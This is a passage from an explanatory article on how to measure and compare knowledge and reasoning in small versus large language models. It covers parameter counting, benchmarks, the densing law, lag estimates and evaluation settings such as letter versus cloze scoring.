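# Small and large language models: measuring the gap in knowledge and reasoning, and choosing which to deploy

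## Model size, and what knowledge and reasoning tests measure

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training, and ranges from under a billion to a trillion or more. Smaller models usually score below larger ones, but the gap varies widely between tests. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, report that their 3-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. That score matches a trillion-parameter model's, but VibeThinker-3B trails larger models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

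Making sense of those two results takes some care over what "3 billion parameters" counts, and over what each test asks for.

### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters are the learned numbers it uses in this computation. Some of them only represent the vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen team lists the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 as having a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, with 2,560 numbers for each token. That makes about 636 million parameters, or nearly a sixth of the model. Vocabularies don't grow in proportion to model size, so a large model typically uses a much smaller share of its parameters to represent its vocabulary.

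An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, subject to its licence. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on models, calls these models "open source" and notes in *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* that users can host them on their own machines and train them further. Their size is also public, whereas the makers of closed models seldom publish a parameter count.

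Training begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. The model probably acquires most of its parametric knowledge, meaning the facts it can recall without looking anything up, at this stage. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text competently but is not built to answer questions. For example, Qwen recommends its base model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base for fine-tuning and research, not for direct interaction.

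VibeThinker-3B is an example of how the later stages work. Xu and colleagues started from an existing base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, instead of pre-training their own. They first applied fine-tuning, which is further training on a selected set of examples. They collected problems with trustworthy answers, had stronger "teacher" models write several solutions to each, and discarded the solutions that reached a wrong answer or failed when run as code. They then trained the 3-billion-parameter model on the remaining solutions. Training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation. To focus on hard material, a second round of fine-tuning used only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that the team's earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong at least three times in four.

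Next came reinforcement learning, which needs no model solution. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Problems that the model always solves, or never solves, are of little use, because every answer in the group earns the same reward. Xu and colleagues therefore weighted each problem by

w = exp(−γ · D(p ‖ ½)),

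where p is the share of the group that was correct, D measures how far p lies from one half, and γ is a positive constant that sets how fast the weight falls off. A problem that the model solves half the time gets the full weight of 1. The team ran this procedure on mathematics, then on programming, then on science questions. Afterwards they trained the model on its own good solutions from those stages (self-distillation) and finished with a round of reinforcement learning on following instructions.

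This recipe depends on answers that a program can check, so it should help most on tests with such answers, a field known as verifiable reasoning. It also uses larger models as teachers, which the finished model's parameter count doesn't reflect. When VibeThinker-3B matches a model with a trillion parameters, the two therefore differ in training as well as in size. The result shows how much a 3-billion-parameter model can hold, but it is weaker evidence of what such a model could have learned without larger teachers.

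Much of this training also prepares a model for a reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before its answer and so uses more tokens. Many current models let the user choose how long the reasoning can be.

### What a parameter count includes

VibeThinker-3B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its main parameters to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, much of the network is divided into blocks called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. The computer has to store all the experts but runs only the selected ones. An MoE model therefore has a total size and an active size, which can differ by a factor of ten or more.

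Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in December 2026, has both parameter counts in its name, 35 billion total and 3 billion active. PyTorchKR's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch users' forum that breaks down the official model card, shows where the ratio comes from. Each of the model's 40 layers has 256 experts, and each token passes through 8 of them plus one shared expert that always runs. Sources differ on the active count, which is 3 billion on the card and about 3.8 billion on the blog of Hugging Face, the site that hosts the model.

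The model's name also understates its total size. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), likewise based on the model card, mentions two components beyond the 35 billion parameters. These are "n-gram embeddings" and a part for multi-token prediction, which drafts several tokens ahead. PyTorchKR puts them at 20 billion and 2 billion parameters, respectively. That brings the total to 57 billion, the size shown on Qwen's Hugging Face page.

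The extra 20 billion parameters are in a lookup table for n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring tokens. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, gives the example of "New York City". When the model reaches "City", it looks up the pair "York City" and the triple "New York City". A hashing formula turns each of these into eight row numbers, so the model fetches sixteen rows. Each row holds 128 learned numbers, and the sixteen together form a vector of 2,048 numbers that feeds into the second layer. Kellogg counts 20.5 billion parameters in the table, or roughly 160 million rows. The table therefore increases what a user must store by more than half, but adds almost no work per token because each token uses only sixteen rows.

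InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* compares that model with its predecessor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at the same nominal level of quantization (storing parameters with fewer bits to save memory). The older model is a 22.13 GB download and the newer one 35.18 GB, although both have "35B-A3B" in their names.

Which parameter count to use depends on the question. The stored total determines disk space and overall memory, and the active count gives a rough idea of the computation per token. The stored total seems better for comparing how much two models know, since experts that are inactive for one token may hold facts needed for the next, and a lookup table can hold facts too.

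No fixed parameter count separates small models from large ones. Xu and colleagues call a model small if it has 3 billion parameters or fewer. Artificial Analysis uses the word for models between 4 and 40 billion, and covers those below that range in *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*. Following that scheme, "small" here means up to about 40 billion total parameters, and the smallest of these, up to 4 billion, are "tiny". Model names are only a rough guide to size. By Artificial Analysis' count, Nanbeige4.1-3B has 3.9 billion parameters and MiniCPM5-2B has 2.6 billion. Qwen4-35B-A3B would be tiny by its active parameters, small by its main parameters, and too large to count as small by its stored parameters. It is probably best to treat it as a small model with a large table attached, and to give both its main and stored parameter counts.

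### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a rule for marking the answers. The tester puts each question to the model, extracts the final answer from what the model writes, marks it, and averages the marks. A program marks whole numbers and multiple-choice letters by comparing them with the key, and marks code by running it against test cases. Short factual answers in free text are harder to mark, since "J. S. Bach" and "Johann Sebastian Bach" should both count, so testers often use a second language model to judge whether the answer matches the reference.

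The average hides some choices. An AIME year has 30 problems, so a single run can only produce scores about 3.3 points apart, such as 93.3% or 96.7%. A result of 94.3% has to be an average over several runs. Guessing matters as well. If a model can work out a share p of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest from n options, its expected score is

s = p + (1 − p)/n.

A model that guesses at random scores an average of 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options and 10% on those with ten. On AIME, where each answer is an integer from 000 to 999, it would score 0.1%.

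Some benchmarks also distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, where the model declines to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, has three metrics. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score ranges from −100 to 100, rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones and giving zero for abstentions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

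A model that gets 40 questions in 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 has an accuracy of 40%, a net score of 10 and a hallucination rate of 50%. A second model that also gets 40 right, but guesses at the other 60 and gets them all wrong, has the same accuracy, a net score of −20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. Measured by accuracy, the two models know equally much, but someone who has to rely on their answers would much prefer the first.

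### Recall tests, reasoning tests and mixed tests

The benchmarks most often used to compare small and large models fall into three groups, based on what their questions require. Artificial Analysis describes what nearly all of these benchmarks contain.

| Benchmark | Mainly tests | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall | Several thousand short factual questions from OpenAI, each with a single answer |
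| AA-Omniscience | Recall | Factual questions in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics |
| AIME 2025 | Reasoning | 30 competition mathematics problems with integer answers |
| LiveCodeBench | Reasoning | Programming problems gathered continuously from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces |
| MMLU-Pro | Both | 12,000 graduate-level questions in 14 subjects, with ten answer options |
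| GPQA Diamond | Both | The 198 hardest questions of GPQA, a multiple-choice set in biology, physics and chemistry |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Both | 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities |
| HLE-Diamond | Both | A revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half for knowledge and half for reasoning |

"Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is a typical recall question. The answer is Michio Sugeno. A person needs only to remember the name, and can't work it out by reasoning if they have never come across it.

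The first problem of the 2025 AIME, by contrast, is to find the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 in which the number written "17" divides the one written "97". In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the first divides the second exactly when b + 7 divides 56. Because b is greater than 9, b + 7 must be at least 17, which leaves 28 and 56. So b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70. The solver needs to remember only how number bases work and some school algebra, but must then work through a series of steps, any of which can go wrong.

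The following question requires both knowledge and reasoning and is built like those in GPQA Diamond, but is far easier. What fraction of a sample of iodine-131 is left after 24 days: a third, a quarter, an eighth or a sixteenth? To work out the answer, a model has to recall that iodine-131 has a half-life of about 8 days and recognize that 24 days is three half-lives, which leaves an eighth. One model might wrongly recall a half-life of 12 days, reason correctly from it and answer "a quarter". Another might recall the 8 days correctly but divide 8 by 24 and answer "a third". Both would score zero on the question.

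The score for a whole test has the same problem. Suppose every question needs one fact and one piece of reasoning, and that a model has the fact with probability k and, independently, reasons correctly with probability r. It then works out a share k × r of the questions. If it guesses at random on the rest, a score of 70% on a test with four options corresponds to k × r = 0.6. That fits a model that has 60% of the facts and always reasons correctly, one that has all the facts but reasons correctly 60% of the time, or one that manages about 77% on each. A single score therefore can't determine both k and r, and the difference between two models' scores can't show whether they differ in knowledge or in reasoning.

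Researchers disagree on whether tests such as GPQA Diamond measure knowledge or reasoning. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), the paper on the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor of VibeThinker-3B, lists GPQA Diamond under "Knowledge" in its results table and AIME under "Mathematics". *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) uses GPQA Diamond as a test of reasoning. Both labels are defensible, and the human results that Artificial Analysis cites are consistent with either. Experts with PhDs score 65% on these questions, while skilled people from outside the field score 34% even with access to the web. Looking up single facts therefore helps little, which is evidence against treating the test as plain recall. But the outsiders lack expertise, which includes learned concepts as well as practice in applying them.

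This ambiguity weakens one popular explanation of why small models do well on some tests and badly on others. Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, under which verifiable reasoning can be compressed into a compact core, whereas open-domain knowledge needs many parameters to cover all the facts and concepts. They cite the shortfall on GPQA Diamond as an example of the need for coverage. The shortfall fits the hypothesis, but it would also appear if a model trained heavily on competition mathematics reasoned less well about chemistry. A shortfall on a recall test would be much better evidence, and separate scores for the two halves of HLE-Diamond would also help.

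Experiments on lookup tables suggest that the hypothesis is partly right but that the division is not clean. Kellogg describes a test by the Chinese company DeepSeek of Engram, an earlier design with the same kind of n-gram table as Qwen4. The researchers switched the table off after training and ran the benchmarks again. The model lost between 56% and 71% of its score on factual recall, but only 7% to 19% on reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the facts. This is roughly the expected result if the table held mostly knowledge. But the model also lost 38% of its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and 64% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These losses may overstate what the table contributes, because the rest of the network was trained with the table on. Still, a model also has to store methods for solving problems, such as the rule for reading a number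 in base b, which the AIME problem above needs. There are far fewer such rules to store than winners of engineering awards.

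## Choosing which models to compare, and on which tests

People compare small and large models for different reasons. A researcher may want to know whether size itself improves performance in chemistry, and so needs two models that differ in little besides size. A company with one graphics card wants the best model that fits on it, regardless of whether that model is better because of its training data, a later release date or distillation from a larger model. A comparison that answers one of these questions usually provides little evidence about the other.

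### What to hold equal

| Question | Hold equal | Main trap |
|---|---|---|
| Does size itself matter? | Design, training data, training method and date | Makers often train the small models in a family differently |
| Which model is best on this machine? | Memory in use, with room for long outputs | An MoE model takes up its total size, not its active size |
| Which is best for a given amount of computation? | Active parameters times tokens processed | A small model may write much longer answers |
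| Which is best for a given price? | Cost per finished task | Prices can change within months |
| How fast are small models improving? | Size or memory | The result is a rate of progress, not a gap |

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how large a model would fit in the memory of each of two Nvidia gaming cards. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of 4-bit quantization, plus about 2 GiB for supporting software (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB) and 6.6 GiB for the cache, which holds intermediate results for 8,000 tokens of text. The RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB, so about 21 GiB remains for parameters, enough for roughly 40 billion. The older RTX 4090 has room for about 27 billion.

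These limits depend on how long the answers are. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would require a cache of about 15 GiB. On the same assumptions, the RTX 5090 then has room for only about 25 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model that fits when giving short answers may not fit during long reasoning, unless the user compresses the cache.

Matching models by computation gives a different pairing. One version of Qwen3.5 has 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, and another has 35 billion total and 3 billion active. The larger one uses about 5.7 times as much computation per token. If the smaller one writes six times as many tokens to reach an answer, it uses slightly more computation than the larger one.

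MoE models tend to outperform dense models with the same number of active parameters and underperform dense models with the same total number, as Epoch points out, so neither count is a neutral basis for comparing the two. It seems best to match on active parameters if the user is short of compute, and on total parameters if the user is short of memory.

### Families built for comparison

The effect of size is easiest to isolate in a family of models that one team trained with one recipe. The best-known example is Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same text in the same order. Researchers have used Pythia to study how models memorise information and when new abilities appear. But Pythia is now dated. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026), Pythia's largest model scores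 around chance on MMLU, the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, so comparing Pythia models on that test reveals little about the effect of size.

Olmicro, which the non-profit institute Ai2 released in November 2026, applies the same idea to a newer design. Its five base models have 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. On Ai2's own set of tests, which covers multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension, mathematics and programming, the average score rises from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest. Ai2 fitted a line to the scores of the four smaller models against the logarithm of their size, and the line predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. This suggests that scores can rise very regularly with size when one team uses the same recipe for every model.

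Even so, that gap reflects differences in training as well as size. The models were pre-trained on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, and the largest had about ten times the parameters of the smallest and twelve times the text. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the largest model's pre-training used well over a hundred times as much computation as the smallest's.

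Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. A developer who scales a model up will normally train it on more text too, and the published scores show what that developer would gain. Someone who wants to know what extra parameters add when the text stays the same can use the 1,707 checkpoints, or copies saved during training, that Ai2 released. Comparing the smallest model at the end of its pre-training with the 2.7-billion-parameter model after 423 billion tokens would be fairer, but still imperfect, because the larger model would be in the middle of its training schedule.

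Olmicro stops at 2.7 billion parameters, so studying models of 30 billion or a trillion requires families that companies released as products. These allow less clean comparisons, because some of their small models were made from larger ones. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) lists several examples. Meta made the 1-billion and 3-billion versions of Llama 3.2 by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (removing parts of the network) and then distilling from it. Google distilled the 2-billion and 9-billion versions of Gemma 2 from the 27-billion one.

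Deriving a small model from a larger one could distort the gap in either direction. As with VibeThinker-3B, help from a larger teacher may make the gap understate the effect of size. But a pruned model may have had too little training after pruning, which would make the gap overstate the effect. Xiao and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why all but one of the compressed models they examined had less ability per parameter than the model it came from. Anyone comparing models within a released family should at least state how the smaller one was made, if the maker discloses it.

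### Age and the densing law

One clear advantage of released families is that their members often come out together. Otherwise, age can matter more than size, and someone who compares a small model from 2026 with a large one from 2024 is mostly measuring two years of progress. In the scores that Epoch collected, Mistral 7B from autumn 2023 gets 18% on GPQA Diamond, while an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model in May 2025 gets 61%. Much of that 43-point gap probably comes from the newer model's reasoning mode, but that is part of what changed in the 20 or so months between them. The 14-billion and 32-billion versions of Qwen3, released on the same day in April 2025, are only about 7 points apart (60% and 66.8%).

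Xiao and colleagues tried to put a number on this progress. They define a model's effective size as the number of parameters that a reference model would need to reach the same score. Dividing by the actual size gives the "capability density":

ρ = effective size / actual size.

For example, MiniCPM-3-4B has an estimated density of about 3, so the reference model would need around 12 billion parameters to do as well as this 4-billion-parameter model.

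To estimate effective sizes, they first trained six small reference models, with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They measured each model's loss on the benchmark answers, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and fitted

L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They then used a set of better-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score. Given any model's score, they could read the curve backwards to a loss, and then solve the equation for N. That last step needs a value for D, which they set at 1 trillion tokens.

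They did this for 29 base models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached over time. The slope of this trend, the "densing law", was about 0.0073 per day, so the highest density doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version that the team published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

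Xiao and colleagues give MiniCPM-1-2.4B as an example. It came out in February 2024, about four months after Mistral 7B, and performed about as well with roughly 35% of the parameters. A doubling time of 3.5 months predicts 2^(−4.2/3.5), or about 44%, so MiniCPM needed slightly fewer parameters than expected. Over a full year, the law implies a factor of 2^(12/3.5), or about 11, so the best 8-billion-parameter model of one year should match the best model of nearly 90 billion parameters from the year before.

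The main reason not to use the law as a conversion table is that it holds D, the amount of training text, fixed. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the team's own equation, more text lowers the loss at any given size, but the method attributes the whole improvement to a larger effective size. Two critics who sign themselves Benjamin and Lawrence raise this point in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), asking whether the law might simply reflect makers using ever more computation to train small models. Xiao and colleagues nearly agree, since they attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. This hardly matters to someone choosing a model, because the maker has already paid for the training, but it matters for predictions, since the trend could slow once makers stop lengthening their training runs.

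The estimates also extrapolate far beyond the reference models, which all have under a billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues say that most of these models perform no better than random guessing on the benchmarks. The method did predict the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters well, which gives the extrapolation some support. But it must eventually fail, because even a reference model with unlimited parameters would have a loss of b·D^(−β) when trained on only 1 trillion tokens. As a real model's loss approaches that value, its effective size goes to infinity, so a small gain in score produces an enormous gain in density.

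There are further reasons for caution. The line follows only the record holders, so a typical small model will do worse than the line predicts. Some makers tune their models to the benchmarks, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and several of them work at ModelBest, which makes MiniCPM. Benjamin and Lawrence also allege missing controls and statistical choices that exaggerate the result, but they don't give details, so this criticism adds little for now. The law covers only what its benchmarks test, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports no such trend for factual recall.

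The law is still a useful warning. Densities rose quickly between 2023 and 2025, even if the exact rate is doubtful, and a six-month difference in release date can matter as much as a severalfold difference in size. Both models should come from the same few months where possible; otherwise, the comparison should give both release dates.

### Gaps expressed in months

Since age matters so much, some researchers measure the gap between models in time. They take a small model's score and find how long ago the best available model had the same score. This lag is easier to understand than a difference in points, and it can be compared across tests with different scales.

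In August 2025, Epoch found that the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card trailed the best models of any size by 6 to 12 months. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores and averaged the time between the two lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 6.3 on Artificial Analysis' composite index. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was 12.4 months.

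The longer lag on LM Arena may mean that small models look better on standard tests than in use. Epoch cautions that makers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the "real-world" lag could be somewhat longer. But LM Arena's votes are also flawed, since people may prefer an answer for its style.

The frontier models in this comparison were closed, such as GPT-5. The 6 to 12 months therefore combine the gap between small and large models with the gap between open and closed ones. Figures for the open-closed gap are easy to mistake for figures on the small-large gap. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January, or six months under a stricter rule for catching up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model,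 Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its lag doesn't show what a small model would lack.

Subtracting the lag between open and closed models from the lag between small open models and the frontier gives an estimate of how much is due to size. Epoch had earlier estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. If small open models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in August 2025, they were perhaps 3 to 9 months behind the best large open models. The two studies used different measures, so this is only a rough range.

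Epoch's data from May 2026 also allow a later estimate of the gap. The hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from February 2026, scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3. The small model was therefore at least ten months behind, near the upper end of the 2025 range. But the uncertainty ranges are 141 to 151 for the small model and 144 to 154 for o3, so the true gap could easily be several months shorter. This weakly suggests that the gap has persisted, but not that it has grown.

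In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a model running on a single 32 GB card would match GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. This is less favourable to small models than the benchmark results, which suggest a much shorter lag, but it is one person's forecast and not a measurement.

Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, tracks how quickly the best open-weight models that could run on a laptop with 128 GB of memory improved. Their top score on Artificial Analysis' index rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 20 is not necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 10. The rise also doesn't show whether laptop models caught up with the frontier, because the frontier was improving too.

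### Tests with room to show a difference

Even a well-matched pair of models will show no gap on a test that is too hard or too easy for both. Both mostly guess on a test that is too hard, as Pythia's models do on MMLU, and get nearly everything right on one that is too easy. When VibeThinker-3B matched a trillion-parameter model at about 94% on AIME 2026, even a perfect model would have solved fewer than two more of the 30 problems.

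The scores in Epoch's 2025 collection show how much the choice of test can change the result. The small model there is LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, from July 2025, and the large one is OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025.

| Test | EXAONE 4.0 32B | GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82 | 87 | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74 | 85 | 11 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 51 | 69 | 18 |

MMLU-Pro was probably close to its ceiling by then. OpenAI's o1 had scored 84 on it in December 2024, and the frontier gained only 3 points over the next eight months, while the composite index rose from 52 to 69. Near a ceiling, lags measured in months are also unreliable. At that rate of progress, a one-point error in the small model's score shifts its lag by nearly three months.

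When models score near 100%, it helps to compare their errors instead of their correct answers. A model that scores 94% makes twice as many mistakes as one that scores 97%, which may be what matters to someone who has to check its work. However, there are few mistakes to compare, and some may be errors in the answer key.

Floors need a different adjustment, because on a multiple-choice test the floor is not zero. Solving the earlier guessing formula, s = p + (1 − p)/n, for p gives the correction:

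corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance),

where chance is 1/n for n options. With four options, a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20%, and 80% becomes about 73%. The raw scores suggest that the second model can answer twice as many questions as the first, but the corrected ones put it closer to four times as many.

The correction only stretches the scale, so it never changes which model is ahead on a test, but it is useful for comparing results across tests. A raw gap of 15 points becomes 20 points on a test with four options, like GPQA Diamond, but less than 17 on a test with ten, like MMLU-Pro. Without the correction, the gap on the four-option test looks too small by comparison. Similarly, a raw score of 25% corrects to zero on GPQA Diamond but to about 17% on MMLU-Pro.

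The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two of the four options and then guesses gets about half of those questions right, and the correction counts some of that partial knowledge as full knowledge. The formula can also give impossible values. Mistral 7B's 18% on GPQA Diamond corrects to −9%, whereas blind guessing should average 0%. Bad luck could explain part of this, but a score well below chance is also a reason to check the answers themselves. The model may have failed to give an option letter, or given it in a form that the marking program couldn't read.

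### Why one composite score is not enough

A composite index averages several tests, so it is convenient for ranking models but poor at showing how they differ. Suppose a new small model scores 90% on mathematics and 20% on factual recall, and an older large model scores 60% and 50%. Both average 55%, despite a 30-point gap on each test, so their ranking depends on how the index weights the tests. If mathematics counted twice as much as recall, the small model would lead by 67 to 57. With the weights reversed, it would trail by 43 to 53.

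This problem has already produced one misleading forecast about the open-closed gap. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in Artificial Analysis' composite index and projected that open-weight models would catch up on that date. Dborin didn't trust the result, so he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks and found that their average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Much of the overall improvement had come from programming. Raschka's figure for the lag on the forecast date was the 93 days mentioned above. He used a different index, so this doesn't test the forecast exactly, but the gap had clearly not closed.

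The same thing can happen with small and large models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the 397-billion-parameter model in the same family came out nine days apart and have similar scores on Epoch's index, at 144.9 and 146.1. The smaller model could still be well behind in knowledge while roughly matching the larger one in reasoning.

The mix of tests also goes out of date. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, estimates that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months, most recently from mathematics and simple programming towards longer tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against measuring all past models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. An older large model may do badly on a recent test partly because nobody was training models for that kind of task when the model came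 out. This is another reason to choose two models of about the same age.

For most comparisons, it makes sense to use at least one recall test, one reasoning test and some questions from the intended use, and to report each result separately. A trial run on a few dozen questions will usually show whether a test is suitable. If both models score close to chance, switching to an easier test will reveal more than adding similar questions, as will switching to a harder test if both get nearly everything right.

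## Running two models under the same conditions

Test settings can change a score by more than the difference between two model sizes. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 0.08% to 93.18% by raising only the limit on how much it could write. Giving both models identical settings removes some of these effects but not all, because a setting that suits one model may handicap the other. It makes sense to keep the questions and marking identical but let settings such as the chat template vary where a model needs its own.

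### Prompts, worked examples and chat templates

The tester first turns each question into a prompt, often preceded by a few worked examples. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give, so they help most when a model hasn't yet learned the format but can pick it up quickly. Their order can also affect the score. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders, and its accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. A test of one model and five orders is too small to estimate the usual size of this effect, but it justifies giving both models the examples in the same order and repeating part of the test with a different order.

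A chat template adds the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Models tuned to answer questions were trained with these markers, while base models mostly were not. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts: a mathematics instruction inside the template, the template alone, and the bare question. Tuned models did best with the instruction and template, and worse without the template. Some base models may do better with the bare question. A comparison between a base model and a tuned one should therefore use each model's own format.

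### Asking for a letter or scoring the answer text

There are two common ways to give a model a multiple-choice question without having it write out a solution. Suppose the question is what Earth's core is mainly made of, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the tester checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester adds each answer in turn and calculates the probability the model assigns to its words, such as "basalt" or "iron".

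A model can have learned that the core is iron and still fail the letter format, because it also has to connect "iron" with "B". In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The eight weakest scored close to chance with letters but above chance with cloze scoring. They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training. It began to handle the letter format on MMLU only after about 400 billion tokens, although cloze scoring had shown signs of knowledge much earlier.

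Cloze scoring needs a correction for length, since every extra token lowers the probability of an answer. The tester can divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or characters. Another method is to rank the answers by

ln [P(answer | question) / P(answer | no question)],

which measures how much the question raises the probability of each answer. This stops "whirlpool bath" from losing to "bathtub" merely because it is a rarer phrase.

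Even with these corrections, cloze scoring understates the ability of strong models. It can't properly handle options such as "none of the above", and it doesn't let the model compare the answers. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when it answered by letter and 69.0% with cloze scoring.

The format can therefore widen or shrink the gap between two model sizes. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters in both formats. The table compares two of the base models on MMLU and on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Random guessing scores 25% on average on both tests.

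| Test and format | Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-Small-24B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, letters, no examples | 42.3 | 78.2 | 36.0 |
| MMLU, cloze, no examples | 34.1 | 46.8 | 12.7 |
| HellaSwag, letters, no examples | 25.1 | 25.2 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag, letters, 10 examples | 25.7 | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| HellaSwag, cloze, no examples | 62.7 | 81.0 | 18.3 |

The gap on HellaSwag depends on how the models are tested. When they must answer with a letter and see no examples, both fail and the gap is 0. Ten examples are enough to teach the format to the larger model but not to the smaller one, so the gap grows to 56 points, which mostly reflects the ability to use the format. The 18-point gap measured without the letter format is a better estimate of the difference in ability. On MMLU, the letter scores are more informative because many questions only make sense next to their options.

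Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and keeping each model's better score. This seems the fairest rule for base models, although picking the higher of two scores biases results slightly upward. Ai2 followed this rule in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), except on MMLU, where it used only the letter format because all the relevant models scored much better with it.

The rule also explains why published scores can be hard to compare. In one leaderboard's cloze results for ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 13B by less than a point (60.2% to 59.4%). In Meta's own results, which use answer letters, it leads by 11 points (78.6% to 67.6%).

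Tuned models can instead write out an answer, which avoids most of this problem. Scoring their letters is still risky if the tester looks in the wrong place. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on the first token after the chat template, where the model didn't reliably put its letter, and it got 21.1% on MMLU. It got 77.2% when it wrote its answer freely. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so the same procedure lowered the three models' scores by very different amounts.

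### Sampling, software and hardware

The software running a model picks each token of the answer using the model's probabilities. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. A second setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. A random seed determines the draws.

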